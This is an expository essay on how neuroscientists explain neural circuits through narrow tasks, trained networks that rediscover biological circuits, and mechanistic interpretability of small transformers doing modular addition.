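The argument for narrow tasks is that a known task limits the algorithms worth considering. If the stimuli vary along only a few dimensions, researchers can find stimuli for which those algorithms predict different responses, then use a simple readout to tell which algorithm the animal follows.

The electric fish is the clearest example. Researchers chose just three frequencies so that two candidate algorithms predicted shifts in opposite directions, and the response ruled out the algorithm that relied on the fish's pacemaker.

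Without a short list of algorithms, researchers would have to sample the stimuli much more widely, and the number of stimuli grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten values per dimension, 3 dimensions give 1,000 stimuli, which take 17 minutes to show at one per second, while 20 dimensions give 10²⁰, which would take about 3 trillion years. Images have far more dimensions. Olshausen (2004), in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, points out that a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰.

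This count assumes that researchers know nothing about how a neuron combines its inputs. If the neuron's response is a weighted sum of 20 inputs, they can find the weights by testing each input once. If the response also depends on the square of each input and on the product of each pair, they need only 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 more measurements. But many neurons also have thresholds, adapt to recent stimuli and respond to what surrounds their receptive field. There may be no short formula that covers all of this, in which case the responses to a few simple stimuli will not reliably predict the response to a combination of them.

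A stimulus space can also be too small to distinguish between mechanisms. Images of steadily approaching objects differ in only one number, and at least three mechanisms fit the LGMD's responses to them. Researchers therefore need stimuli that vary the relevant quantities, such as size and speed, separately.

### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argue that in most cases researchers should break a behaviour into its parts before looking for the neurons behind it. They say that interventions on neurons can show that a circuit causes a behaviour, but that this is different from understanding how the circuit produces it. They point to the common claim that a circuit "is involved in" a behaviour, which restates the result of an intervention without explaining it.

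Loss of dopamine causes the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease, and drugs that raise dopamine partly reverse it, but neither fact explains why less dopamine should make people slow. Behavioural experiments suggested that patients can move faster but have less implicit motivation to do so, because their brains weigh effort and accuracy differently. This led to experiments in mice, where researchers found neurons whose activity tracked the vigour of a movement. Suppressing those neurons made movements less vigorous.

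Krakauer and colleagues also cite the barn owl and find it hard to imagine that anyone would have understood its circuit from recordings and anatomy alone. They may be right, but the owl is a better example of starting from theory than of starting from behaviour. The retina and the locust are partial exceptions to their advice, because researchers studying them started from the spikes of single neurons.

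A narrow task is easier to find in a specialist animal, such as the barn owl, but other species may not solve the task the same way.

Standard laboratory species carry the same risk, according to The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective*. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the neurons downstream of the receptor Gr28b.d seemed to form a dedicated circuit for avoiding high temperatures. Researchers compared several *Drosophila* species and found that the circuit's structure and the temperatures it responds to vary with the temperatures each species prefers.

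### A microprocessor as a test animal

Researchers rarely know the right answer when they study a brain, so they can't easily check whether their methods would find it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers fully understand. (This is the microprocessor mentioned earlier, whose workings the methods failed to recover.)

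The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other engineers had photographed it under a microscope and traced its circuit, which includes 3,510 transistors of the kind Jonas and Kording analysed. A simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on it for ten seconds each, with nobody playing.

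A student of electrical engineering would say that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers, which are small stores on the chip. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead to a description like this.

| Analysis | Result | Why it helped little |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that stores information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
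| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Relating activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | Those transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Correlating transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination across many | Very simple interactions produced the same statistics as brains |
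| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed an obvious influence on the registers in *Pitfall* |
| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes information |

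The experiment with disabled transistors shows the problem most clearly. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all the games from doing so. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped one, and the rest made no difference. Those 186 are parts of general-purpose components, such as adders, that one game happened to need before its first image, so calling some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be misleading.

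### Task, theory or methods

Jonas and Kording suggest three things that would have helped: experiments that isolate a single computation, better theories, and better methods of analysis, such as ones that search for a hierarchy of components.

An addition task could isolate a single computation. Suppose the chip runs one program that adds pairs of numbers and another that only copies them. Any transistor that matters for adding but not for copying is a candidate part of the adder. The pattern of wrong sums could then show what that part does, as with the calculator's cut carry wire, whereas a missing first image shows only that something went wrong.

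But nobody would choose this task without already suspecting that the chip adds. Jonas and Kording make a similar point about theory when they say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Brown had earlier argued for theory with a parable in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014). In it, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to run a monitor, but still does not know how the computer works.

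Krakauer and colleagues blame the choice of behaviour. Ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing serves no purpose, so they don't count it as behaviour. They would first study how the shapes on the screen, the score and the joystick relate to one another, as an engineer copying the machine might, and then ask how the chip produces those relationships.

This advice would work better for an animal than for this chip. The same chip runs *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall*, and most of the differences between the games are in the program. Studying either game closely would reveal a lot about its program but might never suggest that the chip has an adder. Addition is a better task for finding the chip's parts, even though no player would recognise it as part of a game.

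A suitable task, and the theory needed to choose it, therefore seem to be the most important things missing. But Jonas and Kording did not run simpler programs on the chip, so their results don't show whether the standard methods, which failed without a narrow task, would have succeeded with one. They also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. The chip can run any program, whereas a circuit such as the fly's motion detector does much the same thing all the time, which should make it easier to understand.

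### When the task is narrower than the circuit

Researchers made the task narrow by measuring one use of a circuit at a time. The circuits are often less specialised than the experiments suggest. The fly needs its T4 and T5 neurons to hold a course, adjust its walking speed and land. Some neurons in the electric fish respond both to a neighbour's wave and to moving objects.

Narrow, controlled stimuli can hide part of what a circuit does. Krakauer and colleagues describe how, after the early work on jamming, researchers typically applied artificial electric fields to the whole fish. A neighbour's signal also reaches the whole fish, but prey disturb the field at only a small patch of skin. Researchers later tracked fish catching prey in three dimensions and calculated the signals that would reach the brain. When they applied local, prey-like disturbances, they found that a filtering system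 in the hindbrain processes these differently from signals that reach the whole fish. The earlier account of jamming could have been correct without including this difference.

A task can also look narrow to the experimenter while engaging several processes in the subject. In a common motor-learning experiment, people reach for a target while a computer rotates the visual feedback of their movement by a fixed angle. The task has one variable, the angle, and one readout, the error of the reach. Krakauer and colleagues report that people learn from reward and use deliberate strategies as well as learning from errors, and that the mixture depends on the instructions and feedback they receive. The sum of these processes can look like pure learning from errors, and for years researchers treated the gradual correction as a single error-driven process, which they linked to the cerebellum. A simple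 readout therefore does not guarantee a single algorithm, although in this case further behavioural experiments separated the processes.

### The visual area that resisted

Most signals from the eyes enter the mammalian cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1. It is an important test of the argument because researchers have studied it with carefully controlled stimuli for more than 60 years. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many of its cells respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. Later researchers used gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) to measure the angle, width and motion that each cell responds to best.

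This work produced a standard model, in which a cell takes a weighted sum of the brightness at each point in its receptive field, and a threshold and the activity of neighbouring cells then adjust the result. The model describes responses to gratings well. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) report in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that models of this general kind could predict only about 35–40% of the explainable variation in responses to natural scenes. Explainable variation excludes the random differences between repeats of the same stimulus. For V4, a later visual area, the figure was about 10%.

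The complexity of natural scenes was only part of the problem. A model fitted to a V1 cell's responses to gratings predicted its responses to other gratings better than its responses to natural images, and a model fitted to natural images had the opposite weakness. The cell's apparent preferences therefore depended partly on the stimuli used to measure them. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) likewise describes individual V1 neurons as having complex preferences among natural images that their responses to gratings would not reveal.

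Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2005 that as much as 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. They calculated the explained share by multiplying two rough numbers. Olshausen thought it generous to say that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the cells, because electrodes tend to miss cells that fire rarely, produce small signals or do not respond to the usual stimuli. Models explained 30–40% of the variation in the sampled cells' responses, which puts the explained share at 12–16%.

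This figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because it counts every unsampled cell as completely unexplained, although many may behave like the sampled ones. It also measures understanding by prediction, but a model can predict a cell's responses without linking any step of the computation to a part of the circuit. Olshausen and Field's reasons for doubt are more useful. One is that the relay that carries signals from the eyes provides less than 5% of the excitatory input to V1's main input layer. Most of the rest comes from other cortical cells, so describing a cell only by its response to an image leaves out much of what drives it.

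Carandini and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether simple stimuli are to blame. Some would fit a model to simple stimuli and use natural scenes only to test it. They point out that Hodgkin and Huxley derived their equations for the nerve impulse by holding the membrane's voltage at fixed levels, which never happens in a working neuron. Others think visual neurons may be so specialised for natural scenes that researchers need those scenes to find the right kind of model. The first approach worked for the nerve impulse partly because Hodgkin and Huxley knew which variable to control, whereas it is less clear which variables matter in V1.

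### A task for V1

V1 has also lacked an agreed task. Zhaoping (2026), in *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?*, notes that its function remained unclear for decades after researchers had described its cells. She proposes that one of its main functions is guiding the eyes to conspicuous places. Nearby V1 cells with similar preferences suppress one another. If an image contains one tilted bar among many vertical ones, the cells responding to the vertical bars suppress one another but not the cell responding to the tilted bar. That cell's strong response marks the place to look, whatever feature made the bar stand out.

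This proposal gives V1 a narrow task whose output can be measured by where the eyes move and how soon. It also makes the surprising prediction that an item shown to a different eye from all the others should attract gaze, even though people normally cannot tell which eye an image came from. The prediction depends on V1 because it is the only cortical area in which many cells respond to just one eye. Experiments have found this effect. When monkeys searched for a uniquely tilted bar, stronger V1 responses 40–60 milliseconds after the image appeared preceded faster eye movements towards the bar.

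Other evidence conflicts with the proposal. One study found that signals marking conspicuous items arose about 65 milliseconds after the image appeared in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps control eye movements, but only after about 139 milliseconds in V1. If these timings are right, V1 cannot be the source of the earliest signals. Zhaoping calls for replications to resolve the disagreement. She also proposes that V1 limits the information that later areas receive and supplies extra detail when they need it, so even on her account guiding the eyes is only part of its function.

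V1 fits the argument that controlled stimuli are not enough without a known task. But it is weak evidence that the task makes the difference, because V1 also has far more cells than most of the six circuits, and those cells are densely connected.

### The cases nobody remembers

The six circuits are famous because researchers managed to explain them, so they cannot show how often studying a narrow task leads to an explanation. Suppose 100 groups study narrow tasks and 10 succeed, while 100 groups study broad tasks and 1 succeeds. A list of successes would contain ten narrow tasks and one broad one, and groups studying narrow tasks would be ten times as likely to succeed. The list would be the same if 1,000 groups had studied narrow tasks and 10 had succeeded, but narrow tasks would then have no advantage, because 1% of groups would have succeeded with either kind of task.

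The failures are hard to count from the published record. Carandini and colleagues describe a pressure in neuroscience towards "telling a story", which encourages researchers to show where a theory works instead of where it fails. When an animal or task gives confusing results, researchers may also abandon it and publish nothing about it.

A narrow task is not sufficient for an explanation. Gerbils locate sounds using the same variable as owls, and researchers can control it just as precisely, but they still disagree about what produces the delay. The locust's LGMD has a simple stimulus and an easily recorded output, but researchers also dispute its mechanism.

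A fair estimate of how much narrow tasks help would require a list of research projects chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Without such a list, the best evidence comes from individual experiments in which the narrow task clearly contributed to the result, such as the one that ruled out the electric fish's pacemaker as a reference. Researchers who train artificial networks could make this estimate more easily, since they can choose the tasks in advance and count every failure.

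## Trained networks that arrive at known circuits

Researchers can't rerun evolution to see whether flies would evolve the same motion detectors again, but they can train an artificial network on the same task as often as they like. To train a network, they give it examples with known answers and measure the error in its output. A program then slightly adjusts the strength of every connection to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

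Some networks come to resemble an animal's circuit in this way, although nobody trained them on recordings from its neurons. The resemblance can have three grades:

1. Behavioural agreement: the network gives the same answers as the animal and makes the same mistakes.
2. Tuning agreement: units respond to stimuli as particular neurons do.
3. Mechanistic agreement: units play the same roles as the neurons, and disabling matching parts has matching effects in both.

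A network can reach one grade of agreement without the next. For example, a calculator that looks up sums in a table matches an ordinary calculator only in behaviour. Tuning agreement also depends on the method of comparison. Researchers often predict a neuron's responses from a weighted sum of many units' activity. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes a concern that this method may be too flexible to distinguish one mechanism from another. Stricter methods match individual units with individual neurons.

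### Motion detectors from moving photographs

T4 and T5 have several properties that the 1956 model of motion detection lacks. Mano, Creamer and colleagues (2021) tested whether the task of estimating motion could account for them. In *Predicting individual neural responses with anatomically constrained task optimization*, they trained very small networks to estimate the speed and direction of a moving scene. The scenes were panoramic photographs, blurred and sampled every 5° as in a fly's eye, that slid left and right at randomly varying speeds.

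The researchers built in some of the fly's anatomy. Each unit received signals from three neighbouring points. The units formed two mirror-image pairs, and the network subtracted one unit's output from the other's within each pair. Training determined how quickly each input acted and whether it excited or inhibited the unit.

One pair came to respond to moving bright edges, like T4, and the other to moving dark edges, like T5. Each unit also developed T4's arrangement of a fast central input between two slow ones with opposite effects. Nothing in the design required this. For example, one pair could have specialised in fast motion and the other in slow motion. The split into bright and dark appeared even when the researchers trained the network on gratings, which have no natural imbalance between light and dark. The best networks developed mirror-image pairs even when the researchers dropped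 the mirror-image rule.

The match was much better when the researchers added noise to the units' outputs during training. With little noise, the units were only slightly direction-selective and relied on subtraction to cancel the rest of their response. With more noise, they became strongly selective before the subtraction, as T4 and T5 are. Strong selectivity makes the result of the subtraction less noisy. Suppose a unit and its partner respond to a moving edge with 10 and 8, and noise changes each output by about 10%. The difference is 2, with a typical error of about 1.3. If they respond with 2 and 0, the difference is still 2, but the typical error is only 0.2.

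This agreement is in tuning. All three kinds of unit tested became T4-like and T5-like, from one that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold to one that models synapses as conductances. The additive unit failed to reproduce one property: real T4 and T5 cells respond less to preferred motion when null-direction motion accompanies it. But it reproduced most of the others, so no one could have inferred from these properties that a real T4 cell multiplies by lifting inhibition.

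*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* (Clark and Fitzgerald, 2024) describes networks that had connections modelled on the mouse retina and learned to predict the direction of moving dots. Some units came to resemble starburst cells and others direction-selective ganglion cells, in both their responses and their interactions.

### Two opposite ways to detect a collision

In the fly, neurons called LPLC2 detect approaching objects. Each has four branches in the lobula plate, one in each of the layers that receive T4 and T5 outputs. Each branch extends in the direction of motion that its layer signals, so the cell responds when edges move outwards from the centre of its view. More than 200 of these neurons send signals to the giant fibres, which trigger the fly's escape jump.

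Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions*, gave model units the same kind of input, motion signals in four directions across a 60° patch of the scene. They required the connections to be symmetrical, but training determined where motion in each direction would excite or inhibit the unit. The network added up its units' outputs to estimate the probability of a collision. They trained it on objects on a collision course, objects that would narrowly or widely miss, retreating objects and rotating scenes.

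Training from 200 random starting points gave two main solutions, which were nearly opposite. In one, outward motion excited the units, as in LPLC2. In the other, inward motion did. (In 5–15% of attempts, training got stuck with nearly all the connections at zero.)

Surprisingly, a single inward unit detected approaching objects better than a single outward one. Outward units respond to objects coming from within about 30° of the centre of their view, and inward units to those coming from about 30° to 90° away. If objects are equally likely to come from any direction, about 7% fall in the first range and 43% in the second. This advantage largely disappeared when many units covered the whole scene, and both solutions then detected collisions almost perfectly.

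Small design changes altered which solution was more common. When inhibitory signals had to pass a threshold before reaching the unit, the share of outward solutions rose from about half with one unit to almost 90% with 256. With a different output function, networks of fewer than 32 units produced only inward solutions. Outward solutions performed better than inward ones when the researchers added a rotating background to the training scenes.

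The outward units of the simpler design reproduced LPLC2's responses to many stimuli not used in training. The time of their peak response also rose in line with an object's ratio of half-size to speed, as in the locust's LGMD. The tuning therefore agrees here too, but for only one of the two solutions that work. Someone who knew the task but knew nothing about LPLC2 neurons could not have told from the original training results which solution the fly uses.

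### A compass that emerges from random connections

Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, specified much less anatomy in advance. They started with 100 randomly connected units. The network received an initial heading, then a continuous signal of turning speed, and had to output the sine and cosine of the current heading. The only direct restriction on wiring was that no unit could connect to itself. Activity could not be negative, and training penalised high activity.

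Twelve of the 100 units became inactive, and the other 88 formed two classes. Compass units responded to heading and hardly at all to turning. Shifter units responded to both, with some preferring clockwise turns and others anticlockwise. Compass units with similar preferred headings excited each other, and those with opposite headings inhibited each other. Shifters excited compass units whose preferred headings were a little further round in the direction of the turn. This wiring is essentially that of the 1990s ring attractor models, with shifters in the role of the fly's PEN neurons.

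The researchers then cut connections to test these roles:

| Connections cut | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| From compass units | The bump disappeared, but one formed again when the connections returned |
| From clockwise shifters, heading constant | The bump drifted anticlockwise |
| From clockwise shifters, during a turn | Clockwise turns barely registered, and anticlockwise turns moved the bump too fast |
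| From all shifters, heading constant | The bump stayed in place |

Blocking PEN neurons in flies likewise stops the bump from tracking turns properly in the dark. This is the only main case to reach mechanistic agreement, though the match is closer in the algorithm than in the neurons and connections that implement it. A single compass unit in the model excites some units and inhibits others, whereas in the fly EPG neurons excite and other cells inhibit. The model's shifters also connect more broadly than PEN neurons do, and they inhibit compass units behind the bump, which nobody had observed in the fly when the paper appeared.

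Networks trained on slow turns also developed more compass units, while those trained on fast turns developed more shifters. Cueva and colleagues suggest that species that turn at different speeds might differ in the same way. The more recent compass models trained on the fly's own wiring address a different question, since they start with the ring's connections.

### Sound localization: agreement in behaviour

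In 2022 Andrew Francl and Josh McDermott trained deep neural networks to locate sounds in simulated rooms. *Models optimized for real-world tasks* describes a later version that takes simulated signals from both auditory nerves and estimates the direction and height of a sound in background noise. It notes that earlier networks had reproduced several features of human hearing. Like people, they weighted time and loudness differences between the ears differently at different frequencies, and judged height from how each ear filters sound. Francl and McDermott found that these similarities weakened when they trained networks without echoes, noise or natural sounds.

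This agreement in behaviour is not evidence that the networks contain anything like the owl's delay lines. Human behaviour suggests that people don't use such delay lines. Jeffress's scheme predicts that loudness does not affect a sound's apparent direction. If the brain instead compares overall activity on its two sides, quiet sounds should seem closer to straight ahead. Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019) found this effect in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*.

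Newer studies have extended the method but have not settled the mechanism. The network in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* outputs probabilities for a range of possible locations, so it also matches how confident people are. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* uses several network designs to check that its results do not depend on any one of them. It reports that such networks currently give the best predictions of activity in the human auditory cortex but differ from people in some significant ways.

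*Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* models how an animal could learn to locate sounds without being told where they are. In the model, a small inborn circuit is excited by one ear and inhibited by the other, which is enough to distinguish left from right. This crude signal trains a larger network to estimate the exact angle.

### What rediscovery is evidence for

When optimising a network for a task, under constraints like an animal's, produces the animal's circuit, researchers often conclude that the circuit is a good solution to that task. A further conclusion is that the animal has the circuit because evolution favoured performance on the task.

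The modest conclusion is reasonable, since a network cannot score well with a bad solution. But the solution need not be the only good one, as the inward collision detectors show. Clark and Fitzgerald make the same point more generally (Clark also worked on the motion and collision networks). Optimisation can show that a task and some constraints are enough to produce a feature, but it is hard to know how many other combinations would also produce it.

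The further step is weaker still, because different tasks can lead to the same circuit. Mano and colleagues note that the fast centre with slow, opposite flanks also appears in a network trained instead to keep similar images similar when they shift.

Researchers may also adjust the training until the known circuit appears. The result then looks like a discovery, even though their design choices partly determined it.

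### The dispute over grid cells

This problem is central to a long argument about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex of rats and other mammals. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. An animal has several modules of grid cells, each with a different lattice spacing. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to one another. Grid cells appear to support path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements, much as the fly's compass adds up turns.

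From 2018, several groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often this happens. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the training method and the form of the output. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one to count as a success. The search also favoured grids, because they concentrated it on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

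Whether grids appeared depended on the form of the output. Networks trained to report their coordinates did not develop grids. Networks trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells (neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular place) also did not develop them if that activity formed a simple bump around the preferred place. Grids appeared only when each bump was surrounded by a ring of negative activity, which real place cells do not have, and only for particular shapes of the bump and ring.

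A little mathematics shows why the ring matters. Any pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths. A simple bump is made mostly of long waves, with no preferred length. Let the bump have width σ (its standard deviation), and subtract a surround that is s times as wide and exactly cancels the bump's total. The longest waves then cancel too, and the strongest remaining wave has length

πσ × √((s² − 1) / ln s)

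If s is 2, the favoured wavelength is about 6.5σ, so a width of 12 cm favours waves about 78 cm long and a width of 20 cm favours waves about 131 cm long. Units that help reproduce such a target tend to develop patterns at that scale. In the trained networks, grid spacing did increase with the width the researchers chose, so it was not a prediction about the brain. Almost all the networks also had only one module.

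Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that nobody would have predicted grid cells from such networks without already knowing about grid cells. One defence is that an existing theory by Ben Sorscher and colleagues predicts which targets produce grids, so failures with other targets are no surprise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that grids never appeared with targets the theory ruled out, but also rarely appeared with targets it predicted would produce them.

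Sorscher's group published a rebuttal, and two further replies followed. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the argument in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They do not think that sensitivity to settings is fatal to the explanation, since the brain could use the right settings. That is fair, but it shows only that the explanation is possible and adds no evidence for it. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. They also point out that networks that only encode position, without path integration, produce two groups of grids rotated by 30°, which experimenters do not see in animals.

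In their own explanation, path integration has a specific role. If a cell fires at several scattered places, knowing that it is active and that the animal has stepped north is not enough to determine which cell should fire next, because that depends on which of those places the animal was in. In a grid module, the next cell is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, so one rule works everywhere. Combining modules with different spacings distinguishes many more places than one module could.

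Dorrell and Whittington argue that several modules of properly aligned grids emerge from combining path integration, a code from which position can be read out nonlinearly, and biological limits such as non-negative activity and low energy use. These ingredients are better motivated than a specially shaped target. But theorists worked them out after two decades of recordings from grid cells, so they were still accounting for a known result.

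Mechanistic agreement is also missing. Some grid cells respond to heading as well as position, and they appear to shift the activity pattern as PEN neurons do in the fly. Connections inferred from spike timing in living animals fit this account. Dorrell and Whittington list these cells among the features that optimisation-based theories have yet to explain.

Grid cells in a newer model are still somewhat sensitive to design choices. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), networks developed units with periodic firing from every random starting point. But one design change cut the number of clear grid cells from 58 to 3, and another eliminated them. Place cells appeared under nearly all settings.

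The heading network is less open to this objection because its targets were only a sine and a cosine, which contain no bump of activity and no shifters. But Cueva and colleagues tried far fewer variations than Schaeffer and colleagues did, so it is less clear how often a ring would emerge under other reasonable choices.

### Which constraints favour the biological solution

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few simple constraints, especially non-negative activity and a penalty on energy use, largely determine which circuit a trained network arrives at. The task alone often allows many solutions. In networks whose units only add, for example, very different sets of connections can compute the same function. Penalising strong connections during training removes this freedom and ties the network's structure to its function.

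A penalty on energy use can even change the algorithm a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell describe a task with four points at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. No straight line separates the classes, but a third coordinate also moves them apart by some distance. If that distance is large, a trained network uses two units to read the third coordinate. If it is small, the network instead uses four units, one for each corner. Whittington and Dorrell show that energy penalties can produce this switch, which was originally explained by one solution being faster to learn. Reading a gap one-tenth as wide takes connections ten times as strong, which makes the penalty a hundred times larger if it grows with the square of the strength.

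These constraints do not produce grid cells if the network is trained on the wrong task. Anirvan Sengupta and colleagues showed mathematically that a network with non-negative, limited activity and many units should represent position with place cells, not grid cells, if its only task is to give nearby places similar representations. Non-negative activity can turn a square lattice into a triangular one, but only if something else in the training already favours a lattice.

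Sparse wiring has a less consistent effect. It narrowed the range of solutions in the digit-recognising networks of Lappalainen and colleagues, and probably did the same for Mano's units, which had only three inputs each. But the heading network formed a ring even though any unit could connect to any other, so sparse wiring is not always necessary. Penalising long connections, a related constraint, seems to affect where units lie more than what they compute. In visual networks, it produces realistic maps, in which neighbouring units respond most strongly to similar features.

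The effect of noise is clearest because Mano and colleagues varied it while keeping the task and the wiring the same. Few studies isolate a constraint this way. Cueva and colleagues, for example, did not report results without the penalty on activity, so their study cannot show whether the ring depends on that penalty.

Researchers can also use interventions on animals to constrain a network. In 2024 Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a network to predict how a male fly moves and sings while courting a female. The network had one unit for each of 23 types of visual neuron, and they switched off the matching unit whenever the training data came from flies with that type silenced. This links units to neurons much more firmly than comparing their tuning after training. But the network was trained to reproduce the flies' own behaviour, so any match is not a rediscovery. The network was also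 less tidy than the compass. Most units responded to several visual features and affected several behaviours, and the researchers had to silence many units together to disrupt the network's predictions severely.

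## Which of these conditions trained networks meet

The networks in those comparisons were models of an animal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain trained networks for their own sake, by finding the circuits inside them. They borrow heavily from neuroscience, so it matters whether their networks meet the conditions that helped researchers explain the six animal circuits.

| Condition | Small networks trained on one task | Image models | Large language models |
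|---|---|---|---|
| Theory held in advance | Usually, since the task is a known function | Partly, for early steps such as detecting edges | Only for a few subtasks |
| Parts that can be found again | Families of solutions recur, but details vary | Some early features recur | Some features recur, but few single neurons do |
| Narrow task | Yes | Fairly, if the model sorts images into fixed categories | No |
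| Controllable inputs | Yes, and researchers can often test all of them | Any image, but far too many to test | Any text, but far too many to test |
| Measurement and intervention | Complete | Complete | Complete for anyone who has the weights |

### Complete access

Anyone with a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, can read them all and record every unit's activity for any input. They can also switch off a unit, restore it, and switch off its neighbour, rerunning the same input each time. Nobody has done all this to a single T4 cell, but it is routine with networks. The main exceptions are the many leading language models whose weights companies keep private.

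As the microprocessor study showed, complete access does not guarantee understanding. One reason, cited in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, is that fully understanding a circuit can, in the worst case, take a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible combination of 20 units takes about a million experiments, and 512 units would take about 10¹⁵⁴. Networks with an orderly structure need far fewer, but researchers still have to guess the structure to choose the right experiments. The essay also warns of "localization illusions", in which intervening on some units changes the behaviour as expected even though the network does not normally use those units to produce it.

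### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success of this kind concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 makes 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or, here, numbers. Its attention heads carry information between tokens, and layers of neurons transform the result. Their transformer had a single layer of 512 neurons.

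The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which takes products of the coordinates:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

On a single circle, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. The best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

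This closely resembles the sensory cases. The barn owl also resolves an ambiguity by combining several frequencies that agree only on the true value. In the 1956 model of fly motion detection, the difference between two products gives the sine of the phase difference between two inputs, using nearly the same trigonometric identity.

The evidence is also of the kind the four tests require. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula at one frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of all 433 with the formula's values, the network's error rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, and removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%.

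The network first memorised its examples, then suddenly began answering new pairs correctly after about 10,000 passes through them. Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the five frequencies alone could do the task, and found that the circuit had been forming gradually long before the jump, which the network's accuracy did not show.

They knew the task in advance, but found the algorithm by noticing periodic patterns in the weights and activity. In most of the sensory cases, behaviour or theory supplied the algorithm as well as the task, so this explanation is somewhat closer to recovery. They still needed trigonometry to recognise the algorithm. A theory that could have predicted the circular layout came later, when *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derived the layout from the facts that a + b equals b + a and that the grouping of a longer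 sum does not matter.

### A second algorithm, or perhaps the same one

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks, trained to add modulo 59, could add in another way. They called the first method the Clock. In some networks they fixed the attention, so the attention heads could no longer help to multiply. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

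A clock face shows why averaging works. The pairs 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 o'clock. The midpoint of each pair lies on the same line through the centre of the clock, and every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest to. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices.

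The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network's errors matched this prediction. With only one circle left, a Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time and failed completely at particular gaps between the two numbers. With three circles, which fail at different gaps, it was right 91.4% of the time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Changing the width of the network or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other.

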